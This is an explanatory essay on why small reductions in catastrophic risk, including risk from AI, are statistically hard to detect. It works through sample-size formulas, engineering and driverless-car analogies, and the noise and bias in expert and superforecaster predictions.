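# Detecting small changes in catastrophic risk with noisy forecasts and intermediate metrics

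## What it means to lower a small risk, and the statistics needed to see it

A catastrophic risk is the probability that, within a stated period, an event does enormous harm, such as a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic, or an AI system escaping human control. Governments, companies and charities pay for measures that should lower these probabilities, but most individual measures that work probably lower them only a little. Suppose an intervention cuts the annual risk of a catastrophe from 0.3% to 0.27%. If the catastrophe would kill a hundred million people, the intervention saves an average of 30,000 lives a year. But nearly every year would pass without a catastrophe even if nobody had intervened, so an effect well worth paying for can be too small to see.

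The starting figure corresponds to a real forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% for 2028.

### Who needs the number

The size of a risk reduction matters to anyone choosing between safety measures. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models how an AI developer divides its computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. Slower capability research gives safety knowledge longer to build up, but it also leaves the world exposed for longer to AI models at each level of capability. Which effect is larger depends partly on how much protection a month of safety research provides. The paper's value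 for this, 0.086116 per month, is given to five significant digits, but it comes from a fit to someone's judgement about risk rather than from measurement.

Developers' published safety frameworks do not measure small changes in risk either. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) treats the first version of the framework at Anthropic, an AI company, as an instrument for measuring a quantity that nobody can observe. The framework uses test results and other signs of capability to assign a model to one of several ordered safety levels. The level can show that a model has moved into a more dangerous class, but a 10% reduction in the risk would most likely not change it.

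The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a cap on the existential risk that each leading AI company may run, for example 1% a month. A regulator might also want to promise that development will not fall more than a year behind schedule, so that a rival cannot overtake. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) worked out what it would take to meet both limits. In Gan's scenario, the final model's hazard without protection is 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it 5.8 times. With all computing power on safety, each halving takes 2.9 months at the assumed productivity, or about 17 months in all, and development may last at most 30 months. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, no policy can meet both limits. Regulators don't know whether it is that productive, because nobody has measured its productivity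 in units of hazard. The assumed value rests on the AI Futures Project's judgements.

How much funders should spend on reducing a risk depends on how much the spending would reduce it, and they don't have that number. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, built an economic model in which one parameter is the share of the avoidable risk that spending a whole year's GDP would remove, and let it range from 0 to 0.99. With a middle value of 0.5 and a 1% risk of extinction over the coming decade, the best level of spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP. When the risk is low and the spending is ineffective, the best level is zero.

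### One world out of two

The marginal effect of an intervention is the difference between the risk with it and the risk without it, all else equal. In the running example, it is 0.03 percentage points. *Methods in causal inference. Part 3* describes causal effects in general as a contrast between the world as it is and the world as it might have been. We can observe only the first of these. If a person with a headache takes a pill, nobody sees how the same headache would have gone without it. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, gave this difficulty its usual name, the fundamental problem of causal inference.

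Medical researchers cannot observe the same headache both with and without a pill, so they compare groups. They randomly assign many patients to take the pill or not, then use the average outcome in the untreated group to estimate what would have happened to the treated group without the pill. This estimate depends on random assignment, and *Identifying culture as cause* points out that a large sample alone is not enough, because however many headaches a researcher records, the other outcome of each one stays hidden. Random assignment is impossible for a catastrophe that affects the whole world, because there is no second world to leave untreated.

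Even if we could observe the world both with and without the intervention, we would see only whether a catastrophe happened in each, not how probable it was. If the intervention never causes a catastrophe, the two worlds would differ only in the years when it prevents one, about 3 in 10,000.

The effect can also be measured in absolute or relative terms. The absolute reduction is 0.03 percentage points, and the relative reduction, which is that fall as a share of the starting risk, is a tenth. A tenth off a risk of 30% would be 3 percentage points, a hundred times as much. The number of lives an intervention saves depends on the absolute reduction, but people often find the relative one easier to judge. Shulman and Thornley use both in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, where they argue that a set of pandemic measures could cut the annual risk of a pandemic as bad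 as COVID-19 by 0.2 percentage points. Such pandemics happen about once a century, so the risk is about 1% a year and the reduction is a fifth, which they consider easily achievable. The experts in the biorisk survey estimated a much larger relative reduction, of about two thirds. In a scenario where AI lets half of all non-experts synthesise influenza, they put the risk at 1.25%, falling to 0.4% if AI companies guard their models against misuse and the law requires sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

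Log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), are a convenient scale for relative changes in small probabilities. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, while 0.3% has −5.81 and 0.27% has −5.91. The running example, a fall from 0.3% to 0.27%, is a step of about 0.106. A fall from 3% to 2.7% is nearly the same step, 0.108, because it is also a cut of a tenth. A fall from 50% to 49.97% is the same absolute change as the running example but a step of only 0.001.

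A probability of 0.3% can be a frequency or a degree of belief. If 3 in every 1,000 dams of some design fail each year, 0.3% is a frequency, and we can check it by counting more dams. The experts' 0.3% is a degree of belief, which expresses how strongly they expect an epidemic given what they know. Both kinds of probability follow the same arithmetic, but experience corrects a belief about a rare catastrophe much more slowly. A year without a catastrophe is only 1.0003 times as likely if the risk is 0.27% as it is if the risk is 0.3%, so it gives almost no reason to move from one belief to the other.

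Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and they acknowledge that there is no long-run frequency to use because none has ever happened. They rely instead on near-misses, statistical models, trends and published estimates. To explain what a reduction of 0.1 percentage points over a decade would mean, they imagine an enormous set of worlds like ours that differ wherever our knowledge is uncertain. They claim that their recommended measures would prevent a global catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of these worlds. This clarifies the claim but doesn't test it, and they say only that it seems plausible. The size of the reduction matters because they estimate that the measures would cost less than $400 billion and, on cautious assumptions, value the 0.1-point reduction at $646 billion or more. On those same assumptions, the measures would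 cost more than they are worth if the true reduction were below about 0.06 points.

### Signal, noise and power

Medical researchers have long asked how large an effect must be before a study can detect it, and a drug trial is the easiest way to learn the vocabulary. *Sample size calculations* (Noordzij, Tripepi and colleagues, 2010) describes a hypothetical trial of a drug for high blood pressure, with 291 patients in each group. At the end of the trial, 30% of the untreated patients and 20% of the treated patients have high blood pressure.

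If the investigators ran the trial again with other patients, the percentages would differ slightly. The standard error is the typical size of that variation. It is 2.7 percentage points for the untreated group. It is about 3.6 points for the difference between the groups, more than for either group alone, because chance affects both groups' results. The signal-to-noise ratio is the size of the effect divided by the standard error of its estimate. Here it is 10 points divided by 3.6 points, or 2.8.

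A trial can mislead in two ways. A false positive is an apparent effect where none exists. By convention, investigators accept a 5% chance of one, so if they tested twenty useless drugs, on average one would seem to have an effect. To stay within that 5% limit in the blood-pressure trial, they have to disregard any difference smaller than about 7 points. A false negative is a real effect that the trial misses. For example, if the drug lowers the rate by 10 points but the observed difference happens to be 5, the investigators conclude that they have found nothing. Statistical power is the probability of detecting a real effect of a given size. The convention is 80%, and the trial with 291 patients per group meets it.

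Wenqi Gan (2025) notes in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research* that allowing a 5% chance of a false positive but a 20% chance of a false negative puts more weight on avoiding false positives. That suits a regulator who fears approving useless drugs. It is less clearly right for a cheap safeguard against a catastrophe, because dropping one that works could do far more harm than keeping one that doesn't.

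Any three of power, sample size, effect size and significance threshold determine the fourth. Given the sample size, power and threshold, one can calculate the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest effect that a study of that size would usually find. For example, suppose 20,000 chemical plants each have a 0.3% chance of a serious explosion in a year, and half of them are fitted with a new valve. The valve would have to cut the risk by 60%, to about 0.12%, for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

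If the valve cut the risk by only a tenth, the signal-to-noise ratio would be 0.4 and the power about 7%, barely above the 5% chance of a significant result for a valve that had no effect. About one in seven of the significant results would point the wrong way, suggesting that the valve made explosions more likely. People who took this study's occasional significant results at face value would be worse informed than if they had no study at all.

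### The sample-size formula

The number of observations needed in each of two equal groups, for 80% power and a 5% two-sided test (one that looks for a change in either direction), is approximately

n ≈ 7.85 × [p0(1−p0) + p1(1−p1)] / (p0−p1)²

where p0 is the risk without the intervention and p1 the risk with it. The expression looks more forbidding than it is.

The term in square brackets measures the noise. A single yes-or-no outcome with probability p has variance p(1−p), where variance is the square of the typical deviation. Averaging over n outcomes divides the variance by n, and the difference between two independent groups has a variance equal to the sum of theirs. Dividing the bracketed term by n and then taking the square root therefore gives the standard error of the difference.

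The 7.85 comes from the two conventions about error. The threshold is 1.96 standard errors because, with no true effect, the estimate falls further than that from zero only 5% of the time. If there is an effect, estimates scatter around its true size, and 80% of them fall above a point 0.842 standard errors below it. For 80% of trials to clear the threshold, the true effect must therefore be 1.96 + 0.842 = 2.802 standard errors, the same signal-to-noise ratio as in the blood-pressure trial. Setting the effect p0−p1 equal to 2.802 standard errors, squaring both sides and solving for n gives the formula, with 7.85 as the square of 2.802 and the squared effect in the denominator.

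For the blood-pressure drug, the bracket is 0.21 + 0.16 = 0.37 and the squared difference is 0.01, so n is 290.5, which rounds up to the 291 patients. Because the difference is squared in the denominator, small effects take many more patients to detect. In an example from Noordzij and colleagues, a trial that needs 1,000 patients per group to detect a difference of 4.8 points needs 4,000 per group to detect one of 2.4 points.

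The rarer an event is, the more observations it takes to detect the same relative reduction in its risk. When both risks are small, (1−p0) and (1−p1) are close to 1, and the formula shortens to n ≈ 7.85 × (2−r) / (p0 × r²), where r is the relative reduction. For a given r, halving the starting risk then doubles the number of observations needed. Detecting a one-tenth cut from 30% to 27% takes about 3,550 observations per group, and detecting the same relative cut from 0.3% to 0.27% takes about 140 times as many.

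Different conventions would change only the multiplier. For 90% power it rises to 10.51, according to *The experimental design of postmortem studies*. A very lax standard, such as a one-sided test with a 20% chance of a false positive and a 50% chance of missing a real effect, would lower it to about 0.7. This elevenfold reduction is still small compared with the factor of 140.

The formula also assumes that the estimate follows a bell curve. By Wenqi Gan's rule of thumb, that is reasonable when the expected number of events in each group is at least five. For one world watched for a century at a risk of 0.3% a year, the expected number is 0.3, well below that threshold.

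### Three ways to measure

The most direct way to measure the effect is to compare how often the catastrophe happens with and without the intervention, but the running example would need about half a million years of observation in each group. A second way is to ask forecasters for the probability of the catastrophe with and without the intervention, and to treat the difference as an estimate of the effect. A third is to measure an intermediate step towards the catastrophe that happens often enough to study. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) recommends the third approach because extinction cannot be the endpoint of an experiment. It proposes estimating, among other things, the chance that overseers detect a specified dangerous behaviour in time and, if they do, the chance that they stop it. Medical researchers call such a measure a surrogate endpoint when they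 use it in place of the outcome to judge whether a treatment works.

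## How many years of data it would take to see the effect directly

Counting catastrophes is the simplest method to describe. With p0 at 0.003 and p1 at 0.0027, the term in square brackets in the sample-size formula is 0.00568 and the squared difference is 0.00000009, so n is about 496,000. The unit is a world-year, which is one year in the history of one whole world. The study would need about 496,000 world-years with the intervention and the same number without it, while written history goes back about 5,000 years.

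Over 496,000 years, an annual risk of 0.3% produces about 1,490 catastrophes and a risk of 0.27% produces about 1,340. Counts of rare, independent events typically vary by about their square root, so the difference of about 150 has a standard error of about 53. The difference is therefore about 2.8 times its standard error, which is the ratio a study needs for 80% power.

Larger effects need far less. The experts in the biorisk survey expected safeguards to cut a risk of 1.25% to 0.4%, and detecting that would take about 1,800 world-years per group, with some 22 catastrophes in one group and 7 in the other. The starting risk is only about four times as high as in the running example. Most of the saving comes from the relative reduction, which is nearly seven times as large and enters the formula as a square. For small effects, the number of years grows as 1/(p0 × r²). In world-years per group:

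| Starting annual risk | Cut by a hundredth | Cut by a tenth | Cut by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 520 million | 5 million | 160,000 |
| 0.3% | 52 million | 500,000 | 16,000 |
| 3% | 5.1 million | 48,000 | 1,500 |

Some shortcuts reduce these numbers, but not by enough. If we already knew that the annual risk without the intervention was exactly 0.3%, we would need to observe only the treated world, for about 235,000 years. If the catastrophe struck countries one at a time, each with an annual risk of 0.3%, and 100 countries adopted the intervention while another 100 did not, the study would take 5,000 years.

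### Learning from quiet years

Suppose a century passes without a catastrophe, and we want to know how large the risk could still be. Surgeons face a similar question when an operation has never gone badly wrong. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends that they use the "rule of three". Under this rule, if an event has not happened in n independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its probability is at most about 3/n. The chance that an event with probability p does not happen in n trials is (1−p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the largest risk that is still reasonably compatible with the record. For n above 30 the answer is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

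Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb through injury to a major blood vessel. The true risk could still have been as high as 0.4% in one series and 12% in another.

If a world goes a century without a catastrophe, the upper bound on its risk is about 3% a year, ten times the risk in the running example. Lowering the bound to 0.3% takes 1,000 years without a catastrophe. A world with a true risk of 0.27% a year has only a 7% chance of going that long without one, so we probably wouldn't get this evidence even if the intervention worked.

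A century without a catastrophe would provide little evidence about whether the annual risk is 0.27% or 0.3%. The probability of such a quiet century is 76.3% at the lower risk and 74.0% at the higher one, a likelihood ratio of about 1.03. Someone who began with even odds on whether the intervention worked would end the century at 50.8%. A single catastrophe would also be weak evidence. It is 0.9 times as likely in a year at the lower risk as at the higher one, so it would move the same person from 50% to 47.4%. Reaching ten-to-one odds from quiet years alone would take about 7,700 in a row, and the chance of such a run at an annual risk of 0.27% is about one in a billion.

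### One world that keeps changing

These calculations assume that the risk stays the same from year to year. There is no second world to serve as a control group, so we can only compare the years before the intervention with the years after it, and other things change in the meantime. Road deaths in the United States, for example, fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, an average fall of about 2.4% a year. If a catastrophic risk drifted at that pace, it would change by a tenth in a little over four years without any intervention. A longer record reduces the noise but gives the drift more time to obscure the effect. Catastrophic risks that depend on new technology may well change faster than road deaths do.

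Extinction is a further problem because nobody would be left to observe it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that estimates from observed frequencies systematically understate the risk of catastrophes that destroy all observers. Anyone who examines the historical record will find no such extinction, however high the risk was, just as a survey of surviving companies will find no bankruptcies. On this view, the absence of past extinctions is weak evidence about the risk. Thomas, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts that nobody could observe some possible histories, but denies that this creates the kind of selection bias that affects a survey of survivors.

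One argument for Thomas's view is that we were more likely to exist if the risk was low, so our existence favours a low risk as strongly as a quiet record would for an observer outside the world. The dispute matters when inferring extinction risk from a long geological record. It matters very little for the running example, where at most it changes the likelihood ratio of a quiet century from 1.03 to 1. It does not arise for an epidemic with 100,000 deaths, because billions of people would survive to record it.

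### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Engineers faced the same arithmetic decades ago, under easier conditions. They can test many copies of a system at once, and failures on a test bench don't kill anyone. The standard for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation, which still leaves about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

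NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) how long it would take to test a control system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight. A single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years. One failure is too few to distinguish this system from one that is ten times worse. Waiting for three failures would make the chances of error small, but would take 342 years.

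Designers had hoped to avoid this problem by having several teams write the same program separately and using the majority output. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two versions should almost never fail together, and designers could calculate the failure rate instead of measuring it. Butler and Finelli showed that if common mistakes made the versions fail together once in 10 million hours, the true failure rate would be hundreds of times higher than calculated, but a century of testing would most likely show no joint failure. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, joint failures were much more common than they would have been if failures were independent.

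Another option is to start with good reasons for confidence and add to them by testing. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) showed in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that, for someone with no prior opinion about a program's failure rate, t hours without a failure justify even odds that it will run for another t hours. Even odds of surviving a billion hours therefore require a billion hours of flawless running. In one of their examples, an engineer who wants even odds of a million hours without failure, but can test for only a thousand, has to more or less believe before testing that the program will run that long.

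Repairs add to the difficulty, because repairing a program may introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini argue that only another long run without failures could give high confidence that it had not. A world that adopts a new safeguard every year has a similar problem.

Cars fail much more often than airliners, but it still takes a huge amount of driving to measure their safety directly. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. Crashes involving American drivers were killing 1.09 people per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without killing anyone to show that they were no worse than this. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

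If the cars do sometimes kill people but are 20% safer than human drivers, showing this with 80% power takes 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. Showing a 5% improvement takes 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years. The same formula gives about 51 billion miles for a 10% improvement. Kalra and Paddock note that even these figures are optimistic, since they treat the human death rate as known and fixed.

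Critics of this approach point out that nobody puts a car on the road without other reasons to think it is safe. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a post to an engineering mailing list by a co-author of a later re-analysis, makes the same point but adds that strong claims remain hard to prove. Confidence in a car's safety after a period of safe driving still depends heavily on how confident people were beforehand.

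### Where counting works

Counting events can reveal an effect quickly when the events are common and the effect is large. One example is Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in five American metropolitan areas. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. That is about 180 such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,020 over the same distance. A count of 180 would typically vary by about 13 by chance, so noise cannot explain the gap.

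Bias can't explain Waymo's 82% reduction either, though it would badly distort the measurement of a small effect. Many injury crashes never reach the police, and Waymo adjusts the human figure on the assumption that 32% go unreported. Using the older estimate of 25%, as Kalra and Paddock did, would lower the human crash rate by about 9%. Waymo's reduction would shrink only to 80%, but a real reduction of 10% would almost disappear. More miles wouldn't fix this, because the error is in the human crash rate used for comparison, not in the size of the sample. Analysts have also pointed out that the cars use only pre-mapped urban roads (Quartz, 2026), which limits the scope of the result.

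At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which is only a rough guide to city streets, we would expect about three deaths in 271.3 million miles of human driving. If driverless cars were exactly as deadly as human drivers, they would still have a 5.2% chance of driving that far without a death, so even zero deaths would just miss the usual 5% threshold. Waymo publishes no separate comparison for deaths because, it says, it has too few miles. When it combines deaths with serious injuries, it reports about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. This makes a large fall in deaths plausible, but demonstrating a 20% reduction in deaths alone would take about 42 times as many miles as its cars have driven.

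### When a small study does find something

A study that is too small usually finds no statistically significant effect, and when it does find one, the estimate can mislead. *Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) defines two kinds of error in significant estimates. An error of sign is an estimate that points the wrong way, and an error of magnitude is one that is too large. The exaggeration ratio measures the error of magnitude as the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect.

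The 20,000 chemical plants with the new valve illustrate both. If the valve cuts the risk by a tenth, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.075 percentage points. A significant estimate has to be at least 1.96 times that, or 0.148 points. This is nearly five times the true effect of 0.03 points, so an accurate estimate can never be significant. Significant estimates exaggerate the effect by a factor of six on average. An investigator who got one would report that the valve roughly halved the risk of an explosion, or that it made explosions much more common. In a study with 80% power, significant estimates exaggerate by only about 12% on average and practically never have the wrong sign.

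In one published example, Durante, Arsena and Griskevicius reported that women's voting preferences differed by 17 percentage points between phases of the menstrual cycle, with a standard error of about 8. Gelman and Carlin considered 2 points a generous guess at the true difference, since few voters change their minds during a campaign. If the true difference were 2 points, the study had a power of 6%, and a significant result had a 24% chance of being in the wrong direction and would be 9.7 times too large on average. Gelman and Carlin also considered a claim that attractive parents have more daughters. If the true difference were 0.1 percentage points, a study would need more than 500,000 parents in each group to detect it, which is close to the number of world-years needed in the running example.

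Statisticians disagree about how useful these two measures are. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that researchers should instead test against a minimum effect worth caring about and report the smallest estimate that could have reached significance. Gelman (2016), in *More on my paper with John Carlin*, says he would not typically use the measures himself because he does not want to summarise data by statistical significance. Under either approach, nobody who expects the valve to have an effect of 0.03 points should believe a significant estimate, because the smallest one possible is 0.148. A funder who ran small trials of many safeguards and paid for those with significant results would be choosing largely by luck, and would expect several times the actual benefit.

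### Paying for an effect that nobody can detect

Small effects can still matter. If every car in the United States had been 5% safer in 2013, about 1,600 of the 32,719 people who died on the roads that year would have lived. Kalra and Paddock observe that a test that misses a real improvement can delay its adoption and prolong the danger. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, so a nationwide fleet would cover the 215 billion miles in under a month. But a safeguard against a global catastrophe produces only one world-year of evidence per year, however many people adopt it.

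The decision to pay for such a safeguard therefore has to rest on its expected value. Suppose the intervention in the running example costs $1 billion a year. If it works as described, it saves 30,000 lives in an average year, at about $33,000 each. Now suppose we give it only a 40% chance of working, with a 50% chance of doing nothing and a 10% chance of raising the risk by as much as it was meant to lower it. The expected reduction falls from 0.03 percentage points to 0.009, which is 9,000 lives a year at about $111,000 each. A government willing to spend $5 million to save a life would break even at 200 lives a year, or 0.0002 points, so it would have reason to reject the intervention only if it expected less than 1/150 of the intended reduction.

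A statistically insignificant result would be weak evidence that the intervention doesn't work, since a study of any feasible size would probably return one either way. But multiplying the lives at stake by the estimated reduction in risk is also easy to abuse. With 100 million lives at stake, almost any estimate above zero will justify the spending, including a guess by the people selling the intervention. The calculation also can't help set priorities unless the estimates are good. If two safeguards cost the same and the budget covers only one, the money should go to whichever lowers the risk more, and we can't find out which one that is by counting catastrophes.

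## Noise and bias in forecasts of rare catastrophes

Detecting a small change in catastrophic risk by counting catastrophes takes hundreds of thousands of years, but a panel of forecasters can give estimates within a week. A funder could ask them for the risk with and without an intervention, and take the difference as the effect. To judge how reliable that difference is, we can treat each forecast as a reading from an instrument. Forecasts can go wrong in ways similar to a bathroom scale, which may show everyone as two kilograms too heavy, give the same person a different number each time, or respond only to large changes in weight.

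### Bias, missing information and noise

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) splits forecast error into the three parts in its title and illustrates them with coins. A researcher tosses a fair coin twice and asks for the probability of two heads. A forecaster who sees neither toss should answer 25%. If she sees the first toss, she should answer 50% after a head and 0% after a tail. Her answers then vary from round to round, but the variation reflects information because it is related to the outcome. A forecaster who sees neither toss and wrongly thinks that the coin lands heads 60% of the time shows bias, because he answers 36% in every round. Another forecaster sees an unrelated toss and mistakes it for the first one. He also answers 50% or 0%, and his average is a correct 25%, but the variation in his answers is noise because it is unrelated to the outcome.

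For real events, the model replaces the coins with a hidden score, the sum of everything bearing on the event. The event happens if the score is above zero. Each forecaster estimates the score. Bias is the average estimate minus the average score. Information is the covariance between the estimate and the score (how much they move together), and runs from 0 for ignorance to 1 for perfect foresight. Noise is the variance of the estimate minus that covariance.

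Satopää and colleagues fitted the model to forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, whose thousands of volunteers competed in a tournament that an American intelligence agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The volunteers answered questions such as whether Serbia would become a candidate for European Union membership by the end of 2011. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. For forecasts made a month before the answers were known, eliminating noise would have cut a typical forecaster's score by about 50%. Eliminating bias and supplying the missing information would each have cut it by about 25%.

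The project's most accurate 2% became known as superforecasters. Their noise was 0.28 on the model's scale, compared with 1.02 for untrained people working alone, and their information was 0.60, compared with 0.32. Even a training course meant to correct biases worked almost entirely by reducing noise.

About 19% of the events behind these results happened. An error of 2 percentage points matters little when the probability is around 19%, but it is nearly seven times the whole risk in the running example. The model also requires many events with known outcomes, and Satopää and colleagues think it may be impossible to tell bias from noise for a single event. *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022), a paper on superforecasting and systemic risk, concedes that nobody knows how much the methods that worked in these tournaments improve judgements of rare, high-impact events.

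### What averaging removes

If forecasters' errors are independent, some guess too high where others guess too low, so averaging their forecasts cancels some of the noise. Averaging a hundred such forecasts cuts the noise variance to a hundredth of a typical forecast's, but does not reduce a bias that all of them share.

Averaging forecasts in the usual way adds some bias. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, found that averaging the probabilities of untrained forecasters reduced noise, which improved their Brier score by about 0.07, but also increased bias and lost information, which worsened it by about 0.02. The bias arises because a probability cannot fall below zero, so errors around a small probability have far more room above it than below.

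This effect is large for very small probabilities. Suppose the true risk is 0.3% and forecasters' log-odds scatter around the correct value with a standard deviation of 2. The average of their probabilities will be about 1.7%, more than five times too high, and recruiting more forecasters won't bring it down. Their median, or the average of their log-odds converted back to a probability, would be close to 0.3%. Satopää and colleagues found that averaging on a similar unbounded scale removed noise while adding almost no bias.

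The median is not always the better choice, because forecasters sometimes disagree when some know more than others. If one forecaster in ten has learned of a secret weapons programme, her high forecast is the most informative on the panel, but it barely affects the median. The tournament data can't show which method is best for risks around 0.3%, because Satopää and colleagues changed every forecast of exactly zero to 1% before comparing the methods, to keep the calculations finite.

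### The tournament of 2022

The largest test of how people forecast global catastrophes is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In it, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast risks from AI, nuclear weapons and disease. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports the main results. The median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%.

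The two groups disagreed most about AI. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Estimates varied even more within each group. A quarter of the AI experts answered 0.25% or less, and another quarter answered 12% or more. A quarter of the superforecasters answered 1% or more, and another quarter gave numbers too close to zero to see on the institute's graph. Among superforecasters who didn't answer exactly zero, the highest estimate was 100 billion times the lowest.

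Some of this spread reflects people's general outlook. Participants who gave high numbers for AI also tended to give high numbers for engineered diseases and nuclear war. Averaging removes such differences only if the panel includes pessimists and optimists in the right proportions, and the organisers could not know those proportions. The panel's median therefore partly reflects who joined and who stayed. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which many people work on existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

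The organisers put experts and superforecasters on the same teams and paid for persuasive arguments, hoping that debate would bring their views closer together. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months. The format may be partly to blame. Participants debated in written comment threads, and one recalled that replies often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Another wished for live calls. But a later study by the institute traced much of the disagreement about AI to differences in worldview that go well beyond AI, which better software would probably not resolve.

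### Percentages or odds

The wording of a question can affect answers more than respondents' opinions do. As part of the same project, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates. When asked for a percentage, the median respondent gave a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI.

In a follow-up survey, the institute gave people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, including a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning and a 1-in-10-million chance that a random newborn becomes president of the United States. It then asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median answer fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and to 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The median for extinction was 750,000 times lower than 5%, a fall of about 13.6 in log-odds, which is nearly 130 times the effect of the intervention in the running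 example.

The follow-up changed two things at once, so it can't show whether the odds format or the examples caused the fall. Percentages may lead people to think in whole numbers from 1 to 99, and seeing an example with a chance of 1 in 10 million may lead them to give similarly tiny answers. Neither survey shows which answer is closer to the truth.

One of the institute's employees, speaking for himself, expected the wording to sway experts and superforecasters less than the public, because experts had mostly formed their views beforehand and superforecasters are used to probabilities. The institute did not test either group. But even a hundredth of the shift it found among the public would be larger than the effect of cutting the risk by a tenth. Comparing one panel's percentages with another panel's odds may therefore measure the effect of the wording instead of the effect of the intervention.

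### Beliefs that move by themselves

Suppose instead that the funder asks the same people the same question before the intervention and again a year later. This avoids differences between panels and wordings, but everything else the forecasters learn that year also affects their answers.

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began a monthly survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *Introducing LEAP* describes a panel of more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Panelists rated how much AI would affect society by 2040 on a scale that puts credit cards at 7, electricity at 8 and the rise of humans at 10. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that when they answered again nine months later, the average rating had risen from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. Individual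 ratings changed much more than the averages. About 15% of people raised their rating by more than a point, and 11% lowered it by more than a point. Since people moved in both directions while following much the same news, some of this movement was probably noise.

Panelists' views of which level was most likely also shifted. In 2025, superforecasters most often chose 7, the level of credit cards, which 38% picked. Nine months later, they most often chose 8, the level of electricity, which 43% picked. The share of experts who picked 8 rose from 38% to 53%.

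Expectations about AI progress affect forecasts of catastrophe. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports LEAP experts' estimates of the chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. The median estimate was 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10% if it can match the best humans at mental and physical work by then.

A forecaster who accepts both of these figures, considers only these two scenarios and gives rapid progress a 20% chance would put the overall risk at 3.6%. If a year of news raised the chance of rapid progress to 25%, her forecast would rise to 4%. But if an intervention during that year also cut the risk by a tenth in both scenarios, her forecast would still be 3.6%, and anyone who compared her forecasts from the start and end of the year would conclude that the intervention had done nothing.

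### Asking each person for both numbers

The funder could avoid drift by asking about both situations at once. One design gives a random half of the forecasters a description of the world with the intervention and the other half a description of the world without it. The sample-size formula for averages resembles the one for counts. Each group needs about

n ≈ 2 × 7.85 × s² / d²

forecasters, where s is the standard deviation of their log-odds and d is the effect in log-odds, about 0.106 for a one-tenth reduction from 0.3%. With a spread of 2, each group needs about 5,600 people. The quartiles of the tournament's AI experts imply a spread of nearly 3, which would raise the number to about 12,700. There are not that many superforecasters. Two groups of 80, each as large as the tournament's whole contingent, would usually detect only a cut of about 59% or more, even with a spread of 2.

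Most of that spread is unrelated to the intervention, and we can remove most of it by asking each forecaster to estimate the risk both with and without the intervention. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk at 3% without the intervention and 2.7% with it, while another gives 0.03% and 0.027%. They disagree a hundredfold about the risk but agree that the intervention cuts it by a tenth. General pessimism, expectations about AI and reactions to the question's wording affect both of a person's answers, so they largely cancel when we compare the two.

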